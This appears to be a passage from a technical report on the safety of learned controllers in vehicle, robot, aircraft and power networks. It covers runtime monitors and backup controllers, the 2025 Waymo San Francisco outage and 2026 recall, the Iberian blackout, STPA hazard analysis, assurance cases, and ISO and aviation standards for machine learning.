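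| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

With a look-ahead of half a second, each backup alone kept the robot within the limit, but the two together broke it in 3 of 43 interventions. This happened when the monitor switched directly to the second backup during a recovery. The proof covered these switches, but its model left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors. The researchers had to find a sufficient look-ahead by experiment, so the proof does not guarantee the real robot's safety.

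A neural network trained on human driving then steered the robot along an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres from the path and needed about one brief intervention per run.

### Safe actions and impossible missions

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail at its task. For example, a delivery car with enough charge for 10 kilometres can't finish a 7-kilometre route if a wrong turn adds 4 kilometres, even if every later manoeuvre is safe.

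In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) built a monitor that predicts several steps ahead and rejects commands that would make the mission impossible. In a driving simulator, they injected faults that made the planner skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste its travel budget. Monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults. Over 108 runs per method, the new monitor raised the share of completed missions from 44% to 73%. When a learned controller chose the commands, the share rose from 28% to 75% over 36 runs.

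In tests without faults, the monitor also rejected 1 to 11 per cent of feasible commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. The more serious problem was the fallback, which slowed down and followed the lane. It had taken over in all 30 failed missions, and 24 of them also involved a failure of driving safety. Detecting a bad command early is of limited use if the fallback cannot cope with dense traffic.

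### Weak points

The monitor and the backup often use the same measurements as the learned controller, so a wrong reading can mislead all three. If car 3's radar overstates the gap to the lorry by 8 metres, the monitor may approve the acceleration when the true gap is 88.3 metres. Even if the backup takes over at the next step, the car hits the lorry at almost 8 metres per second. Nesti and colleagues run the monitor and backup in a protected part of the chip, separate from the neural network. This shields them from software faults, cyberattacks and delays in the network's part, but not from false readings.

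The F-16 system checks the equipment it relies on and does not intervene if it finds a failure, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. But when it does not intervene, the pilot has no automatic protection. A sensor check can therefore only replace one danger with another unless the vehicle has a second source of data.

**Needless interventions.** The F-16 system's designers ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, followed by "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To find an acceptable threshold, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds were left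 to start a successful recovery. Intervening later annoys pilots less but leaves less room for errors in the terrain map or the predicted manoeuvre.

**Conflicting limits.** Suppose one filter requires car 3 to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more to avoid the lorry, while another limits its braking to 3 so that car 4 can stop behind it. No command satisfies both filters. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. Separate filters might deal with the ground first and let the aircraft cross the boundary. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it is more expensive to develop. Guardrails makes a single decision based on the smallest margin among all its limits, though its one backup manoeuvre must then satisfy them all. Combining the filters also works only if the system acts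 early enough. By the time car 3 needs to brake at 4, there may be no acceptable command left.

A backup controller may have no safe place to stop. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit, but they may eventually run out of fuel. A car can stop, but whether stopping in a motorway lane is safe depends on the cars behind it.

### Fallbacks in a network

In the convoy, car 4's contract assumes that car 3 never brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared. A backup that brakes at 5 preserves this assumption. Suppose, however, that car 3's manufacturer fits stronger brakes and lets the backup use 8. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, car 3 now stops in 56 metres instead of 90, while car 4 still needs 93, including its delay of a tenth of a second. To stay 2 metres away, car 4 needs a gap of almost 39 metres instead of 5. The target gap of 52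 metres is still enough, but if a disturbance has shortened it to 30 metres, car 4 will hit car 3 during an emergency stop. Car 3's guarantee to its neighbours therefore has to cover its backup as well as its learned controller.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, point out that two robots with different abilities can each brake within their physical limits and still come too close before they stop. The researchers therefore simulate both backup manoeuvres together. A robot that meets several others must also satisfy the condition for every pair with a single command. To make this possible, the filter blends preferred and backup commands in the same proportion for every robot in an interacting group, using the largest share of the preferred commands that keeps every pair recoverable. This resolves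 conflicts within the group, but one difficult encounter can slow robots that were in no danger. The researchers tested the method in simulations with up to 30 robots and in experiments with five types of robot.

Xu and colleagues apply joint braking to learned driving. At every step, each vehicle broadcasts its state and route and predicts what would happen if all the vehicles braked to a standstill along their routes. A safety filter then adjusts the vehicle's learned command so that this joint stop remains safe. In simulations of a roundabout and an intersection, the filter prevented every collision the learned policies would otherwise have caused. In tests based on recorded traffic, with 1,264 human-driven vehicles and 115 kilometres of driving, the filtered policies also had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14 per cent shorter than the human drivers'.

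Driving 115 kilometres without a collision rules out only collision rates above about one per 38 kilometres, by the 3/n rule, so the safety claim rests on the proof. The proof assumes that all vehicles cooperate, that their messages arrive reliably and without delay, and that a collision is still avoidable whenever a new vehicle joins. A car that merged 52 metres ahead of car 3 at half car 3's speed would break the last assumption.

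Vehicles can also protect one another by committing to backup paths in advance. In *Multi-Agent gatekeeper*, a 2025 paper on formation flight over cities, each aircraft plans a preferred path, a backup path that ends in a set of states where it can remain safe, and a time to switch from one to the other. *R3R* (2025) extends such plans to vehicles that replan at different times. Each new plan must avoid the paths the other vehicles have committed to, including their backups, so a vehicle that has to use its backup follows a path its neighbours have already allowed for.

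This works only if the vehicle can still follow its committed path, which a burst tyre or an icy road may prevent. Traffic can also stop even when vehicles stay safely apart, since a fallback that is harmless when one car uses it can block a road when many use it at once.

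## Failures of deployed networks

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, stopped driverless cars blocked streets, buses and emergency vehicles. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark across the area where Waymo runs its driverless taxis.

### Eight hundred cars and one help desk

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote human operator to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

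Waymo (2026) filed a timeline with the state regulator. At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 pm the company began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm the requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

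The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers retrieved the rest by hand. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way.

City documents repeat these figures but do not confirm them independently. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) takes the number of stops from Waymo and infers up to 64 retrievals from the remaining 4 per cent. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 after a public hearing. Four per cent of 1,593 is 63.7, so "over 96 per cent" allows at most 63 retrievals, and the sources agree. SFCTA's statement that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled seems to confuse stops with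 cars.

The city's records confirm that the disruption was serious. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved a stopped Waymo blocking public transport. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because its cars still had to get off the road.

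### How the queue formed

Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars share ten operators, each of whom can answer one request a minute. On a normal day, each car requests help once every 200 minutes of driving, so the operators receive four requests a minute and can answer ten.

In a power cut, each car makes one request for every 40 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars were moving, they would make 20 requests a minute, so a queue forms. It grows until 400 cars are waiting and the other 400, still driving, make only ten requests a minute. Each waiting car then stands still for about 40 minutes.

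A fleet of 200 cars with the same operators would make only five requests a minute in the same power cut and would hardly wait. This fits Waymo's explanation that it introduced the confirmations early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Testing one car at a dark junction would not have revealed the problem, because an operator would have answered at once. Each car's contract in effect assumes a prompt answer, and whether the operators can guarantee one depends on how many other cars are sending requests.

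The telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. Between about 3 and 8 pm, city dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. Dispatchers trying to report blocked streets and the cars blocking them were therefore waiting for the same company. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the line during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

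### Remedies and rules

Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In the example above, halving the requests would bring them down to the operators' capacity. But the cars share the blackout marking as well, so a wrong one could mislead all of them at once.

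In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More operators would help, but a company would have to pay staff who were idle most days.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules that California adopted in April 2026. Companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an order. The DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, can also limit fleet size when public safety requires it. The announcement does not mention the power cut, and the 30-second limit applies to calls from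 emergency workers, not to requests from cars.

A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates passenger service. San Diego's transport operator objected to Waymo's planned expansion, citing the San Francisco power cut and the risk that stopped cars would block its buses and trolleys. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) set the objection aside because its staff could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. The staff had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during operational disruptions, and they approved the expansion on 14 August 2026.

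San Francisco wants the state to go further and require emergency plans that companies test with local agencies and update as their fleets grow. SFMTA argues that systemic risk increases with the number of vehicles. This is plausible because more cars would lengthen the queue for operators, unless a company adds operators as fast as cars or reduces how often each car needs one.

### One defect in 3,871 cars

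In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because their software could take them into closed construction zones on freeways. The defect affected every Waymo car that could drive on freeways without a human driver. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates that 100 per cent of the recalled cars had the defect. They all ran the faulty software, though a given car would not necessarily enter every closed zone.

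The report describes 13 events on three dates:

| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes |

After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. Despite these improvements, in the May events the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, on 8 June, decided to issue a recall. It had not yet deployed the corrected software when it filed the report. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026), this was the company's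 second recall in just over a month.

Twelve of the 13 events occurred on two days. The report doesn't say whether the cars encountered the same closure, but a difficult road layout would produce this pattern because all the cars ran the same software.

A company could release new software to a few cars first, but a small trial may take a long time to reveal a rare problem. If one car in 1,000 meets a confusing closure each day, the first case in a trial of 50 cars would take 20 days on average to occur. The whole fleet would meet about four a day, so a full release would reveal the defect quickly but expose thousands of cars to it.

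Sharing software also makes repair easier. Once engineers have a working correction, they can install it in every car, whereas a human driver who learns to recognise a closed ramp does not teach everyone else. However, the correction may introduce another shared defect.

### What crash rates measure

These events happened to a fleet with a good crash record. The latest peer-reviewed study of the whole fleet, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to the review in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

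Waymo has applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table gives the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human figure for injuries is adjusted for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo also weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

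In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read descriptions of driverless-car incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Its rate was 91 per cent lower for crashes in which it ran into the vehicle ahead and 40 per cent lower for those in which it was hit from behind.

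IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars crashed 76 per cent less often than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent less often in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco show 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures are not directly comparable, because the IIHS figure covers all crashes worth reporting, not just those with injuries, and the years and human benchmarks also differ.

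Waymo's crash rate can be low despite the events of 20 December because its comparison includes only crashes in which something touched a Waymo vehicle. A car that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes does not add to the count. The human benchmark also does not cover freeways, where the construction-zone defect appeared.

Even a count that included blocked roads would not show whether the failures happened at the same time. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping in the road on any given day, the fleet averages one stop a day. That average and the rate per mile are the same whether the stops are independent or share a cause. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is roughly one in ten million, and a single tow truck could usually cope. If every stop has the same cause, no car stops on about 999 days in 1,000, and the entire fleet stops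 on the other.

Clustering also widens the margin of error. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals from a Poisson distribution, which assumes that crashes happen independently. This is probably roughly true for ordinary collisions, but if crashes came in groups of four, the real margin would be twice as wide as the calculated one.

Driving more miles is a poor way to reduce uncertainty about shared causes of failure, because only the occasions when the cause arises count as trials. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to go through about 30 citywide power cuts without jamming to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in ten would jam it. A fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles and meet only a few such power cuts.

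### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The devices involved were conventional automation, such as protective switches with fixed settings, rather than learned controllers.

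Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid instead of doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows through the line.

That morning the voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably from 10:30. Later the grid also developed oscillations, which the Spanish and French operators damped by following an agreed procedure. This worked, but it reduced the load on the lines and so raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. Earlier, low voltage during the oscillations had required operators to disconnect some of their shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. They switched these by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the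 reactor capacity was connected. The remaining steps took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants in Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces producing 928 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
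| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco are out |

The three groups of plants had been producing 2,010 megawatts. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost a total load of 25,638 megawatts, almost 13 times as much. Restoring the supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

### Voltage controls that did not respond

Several controls that might have held the voltage down did little or raised it. According to ENTSO-E, many renewable plants in Spain kept reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts absorbs only 12 when its output falls to 60. This drop in absorption raises the voltage, even if it is already too high. Some plants could also change their output very quickly, and when they did, the voltage changed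 just as quickly.

Some conventional power stations did not adjust their reactive power as they were supposed to. The rule required them to match a reference value at least 75 per cent of the time, but it did not specify how fast they had to respond and set no financial penalty for non-compliance.

Spain also allowed its main network to operate at up to 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which generators disconnect, whereas Portugal's limit was 420. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings either departed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the system. The first kind of fault means that a device broke its contract, and the second that the contracts themselves were incompatible.

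A generator disconnects at high voltage to protect its equipment, which is sensible for that generator. But if it was absorbing reactive power, it stops doing so when it disconnects, so the voltage rises for its neighbours and may trip them too. Kanno and colleagues described this problem with circular contracts, in which each component's departure releases the next from its guarantee.

Whether the cascade continues depends on how the plants' settings are spaced and how much each disconnection raises the voltage. Suppose ten plants are set to disconnect at 436, 437 and so on up to 445 kilovolts, and a disturbance raises the voltage to 436.1. The first plant trips. If each disconnection adds 0.8 kilovolts, the voltage reaches 436.9 and the cascade stops. If each adds 1.2, the voltage reaches 437.3, the second plant trips, and the cascade continues until all ten have disconnected. Nobody could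 predict the outcome from one plant's setting alone.

The emergency plans automatically disconnected customers but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps when the frequency falls because generation is too low, but it also tends to reduce the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. ENTSO-E says the plans failed because the problem was excessive voltage, and recommends that future plans account for fast voltage changes.

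Once the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, by contrast, the collapse could not spread through them. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports that a small area of south-western France suffered brief disruption and that the rest of Europe's grid had no significant disturbance. None of Portugal's generators had disconnected before 12:33:18, but the country was still connected to Spain and lost its supply as well.

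The panel found no single cause, and its members say the solutions are already technically feasible. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) stresses that neither too much renewable energy nor a lack of inertia (the resistance of heavy rotating machines to changes in frequency) caused the collapse. Engineers could have read every one of these settings in advance, which is discouraging for designers of learned controllers because controllers that people can understand individually may still combine badly.

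### Comparing the mechanisms

The three cases need different remedies because the components affected one another, or failed together, for different reasons.

| Event | Main mechanism | Could a test of one unit have revealed it? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco stoppage | Cars shared a limited number of operators | No, because one car would have received a quick answer | The number of requests or the capacity to answer them |
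| Freeway recall | Cars shared defective software | Yes, if testers had included a suitable closure | The software in every car |
| Iberian blackout | Protection of individual plants raised the voltage for others | Only in part, by showing that a setting broke the rules | Protection settings and voltage control across the grid |

Diversity would have helped with the recall, since cars with different software might have recognised the closures. It would have helped less in San Francisco if all the cars had still called the same operators. More operators could not have stopped a car that entered a construction zone without realising it needed help. On the grid, diversity did not help, since plants of different makes disconnected in response to the same voltage.

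These mechanisms can occur together. The cars in San Francisco relied on the same help desk and followed the same rule, so many of them requested confirmation in the same conditions. Waiting was also a form of local protection, meant to keep a car from entering a junction at the wrong moment. Better local judgement would have reduced the load on the operators, and more operators would have shortened the delays caused by the same caution.

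Adding protection to each unit does not always improve the network. Engineers have to ask what happens when every unit uses its protection at once, and whether a unit that uses its protection makes its neighbours more likely to need theirs. In San Francisco, stopped cars worsened the congestion, which may have delayed other cars. On the Iberian grid, this feedback was much stronger and faster.

### What incident reports leave out

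Incident reports seldom include the number of similar occasions that passed without a failure. Waymo mentions smaller outages in which its confirmation system worked, but not how many there were. If there were 50, the December failure would look like a rare result of unusual scale, but it would be much more worrying if there were only two.

Averted failures are even harder to count. Some of the cars that waited for confirmation might otherwise have driven into crossing traffic, and some of the generators that disconnected might otherwise have been damaged, prolonging the blackout. The reports do not estimate either number. Because an averted failure leaves no incident to investigate, anyone who removed these protections because of the harm they caused would be ignoring their benefit.

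The records of visible failures are incomplete too. SFMTA says its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork and that its count of blocked public transport is far too low. It also struggled to separate the effects of stopped cars from those of the power cut. Waymo has the detailed data but declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

An investigation can also make a chain of events look more inevitable than it was. ENTSO-E's panel identified many factors that contributed to the Iberian blackout, but listing them does not show how likely they were to coincide or which would have been cheapest to remove. Researchers could investigate this by simulating the day again with one change at a time, such as faster reactors or wider gaps between protection settings.

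California's new rules will provide part of the missing information by requiring companies to report immobilised vehicles as well as miles driven. To identify averted failures, Waymo could examine the confirmation requests that its operators refused and simulate what each car would have done without the check. This would show how much protection the company gives up when it lets cars act without confirmation.

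## Hazard analysis, assurance cases and standards

To find hazards before they cause a failure, engineers use structured judgement, in which experts follow a set procedure to list what could go wrong, record why they believe the system is safe, and let reviewers challenge the record. A listed hazard is usually easy to confirm, but nobody can tell from the list whether it is complete.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

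Leveson argues for analysing the whole system because accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Suppose car 2 broadcasts the position of its roof antenna, which is 3 metres ahead of its rear bumper, and car 3 treats this as the position of the bumper. When car 3 tries to stop 2 metres behind car 2, it hits the bumper a metre before its intended stopping point. Both devices would have passed their tests, and making them more reliable would not have prevented the collision. The fault is in how the devices were combined, because neither specification states which point on the car the position refers to.

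*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) treats safety as a control problem. In this view, an accident happens when the system as a whole doesn't enforce a necessary limit, such as a minimum gap between vehicles. Machines, drivers, managers and regulators all help to enforce these limits, and a broken component is only one reason enforcement may fail.

Engineers who build assurance from the parts can reply that they can translate each system hazard into constraints on components. Here, car 2 must broadcast the position of its bumper and car 3 must interpret it that way. Let Gᵢ be the set of behaviours that component i's constraint permits, E the behaviours in which the assumptions about the outside world hold, and H the hazardous behaviours. The translation succeeds if

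G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ ∩ E ∩ H = ∅,

which means that no behaviour satisfying all the constraints and assumptions is hazardous.

A theorem prover can sometimes check this condition, but people have to make sure that H includes every hazard and that the model includes every relevant quantity, such as the distance from antenna to bumper. They also need evidence that each component can satisfy its constraint, and they must review the translation whenever the system changes.

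Leveson accepts much of this reply, since her own method also produces constraints on components. She objects to starting from the components' specifications instead of from the losses people want to prevent. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, recommends modelling the whole system first, because examining the AI component alone would miss some risks. It then recommends dividing those risks into manageable parts.

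### A neural autopilot in formation flight

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to a hypothetical flight test before anyone had designed the system in detail. A neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A safety filter would adjust the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside permitted airspace, and a safety pilot on board could take over. One of the two candidate aircraft was the X-62A, which later carried Guardrails.

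The researchers began with five losses: injury or death, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure. They then listed six hazards, which are conditions that, in unfavourable surroundings, could lead to a loss. These included flying too close to another aircraft, losing control and leaving the permitted airspace. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, such as "the aircraft shall not leave the permitted airspace".

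The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows what controls what and which information comes back. Inside the wingman it works as follows:

1. The network sends the filter its desired pitch, roll, yaw and speed.
2. The filter passes the command on or replaces it with the closest safe one.
3. A selector sends the aircraft either the filtered command or the safety pilot's.
4. An envelope monitor tells the selector to switch to the pilot if the aircraft exceeds a flight limit or the pilot asks for control.
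5. The aircraft's sensors and radio report the positions of both aircraft to the network, the filter, the monitor and the crew.

The diagram shows that the pilot, who is the last line of defence, can request control from the selector only through the envelope monitor, so a fault in the monitor could disable both protections. The researchers therefore require a faulty monitor to give control to the pilot by default, which helps only if something detects the fault.

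The analysts then examine each command in the diagram. They ask whether it could cause a hazard if the controller gives it in the wrong situation, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The answers are called unsafe control actions. For the filter's command to the selector alone, the analysis produced 16 requirements, including these:

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Resulting constraint |
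|---|---|---|
| The filter sends an unsafe command | The aircraft is flying at an angle outside the filter's design range | The filter must work throughout the range that the envelope monitor allows |
| The filter sends an unsafe command | It gives speed in feet per second, but the selector expects knots | The filter must use the selector's units |
| The filter sends a command too late | Its calculation overruns the time available | The filter must finish within part of its time slot |
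| The filter sends no command | The connection drops out | The selector must alert the pilot |
| The filter sends no safe command | Someone switches it on when the aircraft are already too close | The crew's interface must check the distance and warn them first |

The units mistake resembles the antenna mistake. A command to fly at 300 knots would be sent as 506 feet per second, and the selector would read it as 506 knots.

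The analysis also changed the proposed design. The researchers added feedback signals between the crew and the controllers, and decided that the interface should check any new airspace boundary before passing it to the filter, in case the aircraft was already too close to turn away.

Many of the constraints are still too vague to test. They require "reasonable" checks and "appropriate" contingency plans, and Hobbs and colleagues leave the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms to later design work. Several constraints also depend on the safety pilot. For example, the filter does not account for the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, so the pilot must watch for it. An aircraft without a pilot would need another way to satisfy these constraints.

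### Joining component arguments

Hobbs and colleagues planned to use their results in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim, such as "no car in the convoy hits the car ahead", into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. ScenicProver generates such a case from its proofs, tests and assumptions.

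A supplier can write the argument for one component, and the engineers responsible for the whole system can insert it into their own argument where they need that component's claim. As with contracts, the supplier's claim must be strong enough and its assumptions must hold in the new system. But an assurance case can also include claims that rest on expert judgement.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, show how much such an argument has to cover. In their hypothetical system, neural networks use images from cameras on an aircraft's nose and wings to estimate its position on the runway after touchdown, and an autopilot steers it to the centre line. The case has to establish three properties:

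- Intent: the specified behaviour is what the users need.
- Correctness: the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything else the system does is harmless.

The last is probably the hardest to establish for a neural network, because nobody can list everything it has learned to do. Paul and colleagues argue that evidence about a network's accuracy, robustness and training data is useful only if the argument connects it to the aircraft's hazards. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy.

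A hidden shared assumption can defeat a joined case even when every component argument is valid. Suppose the formation autopilot steers dangerously close to the lead aircraft on one flight in 100, and the filter misses one such command in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one dangerous approach in 100,000 flights. But the autopilot and the filter use the same report of the lead aircraft's position. If that report is wrong enough to mislead them both on one flight in 1,000, the true risk is about 100 times the calculated one.

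The accuracy of the position report may be an explicit assumption in both component arguments, but the joined case still fails because it treats the filter as independent protection against the network's errors. To find such problems, engineers can collect the assumptions from all the arguments and look for those that several claims rely on or that one event could violate together. In the flight test, the pilot can check the lead aircraft's position by looking out of the window, but an unmanned aircraft would not have that independent source.

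Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines. Its developers carried out a dependent failure analysis, which is a search for events that could make several parts fail together. Such a search is much less likely to find an assumption that nobody wrote down, such as the one about the antenna.

### Two rules for combining car components

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check a component. Less critical functions need only ordinary quality management (QM).

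One rule lets them split a strict requirement between two elements:

| Original grade | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |

Each element must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. For example, if a camera system and a radar system could each stop the car before an obstacle, engineers could split a grade D requirement to do so into a grade B requirement on each system. They must still integrate the two systems to grade D. The rule reflects a judgement that two separate mistakes are much less likely than one. It is not a probability calculation, because the grades are not failure rates.

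The other rule, freedom from interference, applies to elements that share a vehicle's computers or wiring. A failure in one element must not make another violate a safety requirement. If engineers can show this, for example with memory protection and fixed time slots, they can run a grade A program beside a grade D program. Otherwise they have to develop both to grade D.

Independence is a stronger condition because it also excludes common causes of failure, such as the same defect in two isolated computers. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is faults shared by identical copies of software.

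It is difficult to show that learned elements fail independently, even when their networks differ. Engineers can search design documents for a shared power supply or software library and ask whether two suppliers used the same training images. But no design document lists the inputs that are hard for both networks, so engineers would have to measure how often the two fail together. Confirming a joint error rate of at most one in a million would take about three million independent test images without a joint error.

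It is easier to defend a D and QM split in which a simple conventional brake must meet the whole grade D requirement without relying on the learned controller, as in the Simplex architecture.

### Standards for learned components in late 2026

Most of the rules written specifically for learned components are still drafts or guidance:

| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Machine learning in aviation |
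| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | AI that assists or cooperates with people in aviation |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026 for comments by 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | AI in road vehicles |
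| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Still in draft in 2025 | AI and functional safety across industries |

**Aviation.** A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on machine learning since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft standard, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a planned publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, now gives the planned date as the end of 2026.

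The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It therefore excludes controllers trained by reinforcement learning, for which EUROCAE plans a separate analysis by June 2027. It also applies only up to level C on aviation's scale, the level for components whose failure might greatly increase the crew's workload. The highest level, A, is for components whose failure could be catastrophic.

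The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE keeps aviation's existing system-level hazard assessment and uses it to set requirements for the learned component. It equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds. Leveson would object that a component can meet its threshold and still contribute to an accident. The approach therefore depends on the system-level assessment setting the right requirements.

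Similarly, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) states in Issue 02 of its concept paper that it will initially accept no learned components containing items at level A or B. EASA does not let applicants lower the assurance level of items inside a learned component. When applicants duplicate a function to make it more reliable, EASA expects them to check that errors in the copies are uncorrelated. A level C learned controller might still contribute to a critical function if an independent conventional element had to meet the stricter requirement.

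EASA also expects applicants to do the following for the whole system:

- detect inputs outside the stated operating conditions and respond safely
- use the network's measured performance to estimate failure probabilities for the safety assessment
- record data in service to check that the design assumptions still hold

It acknowledges that machine-learning probabilities are difficult to relate to safety analysis. The last demand is especially relevant to interacting controllers, because updating one can invalidate assumptions made about another.

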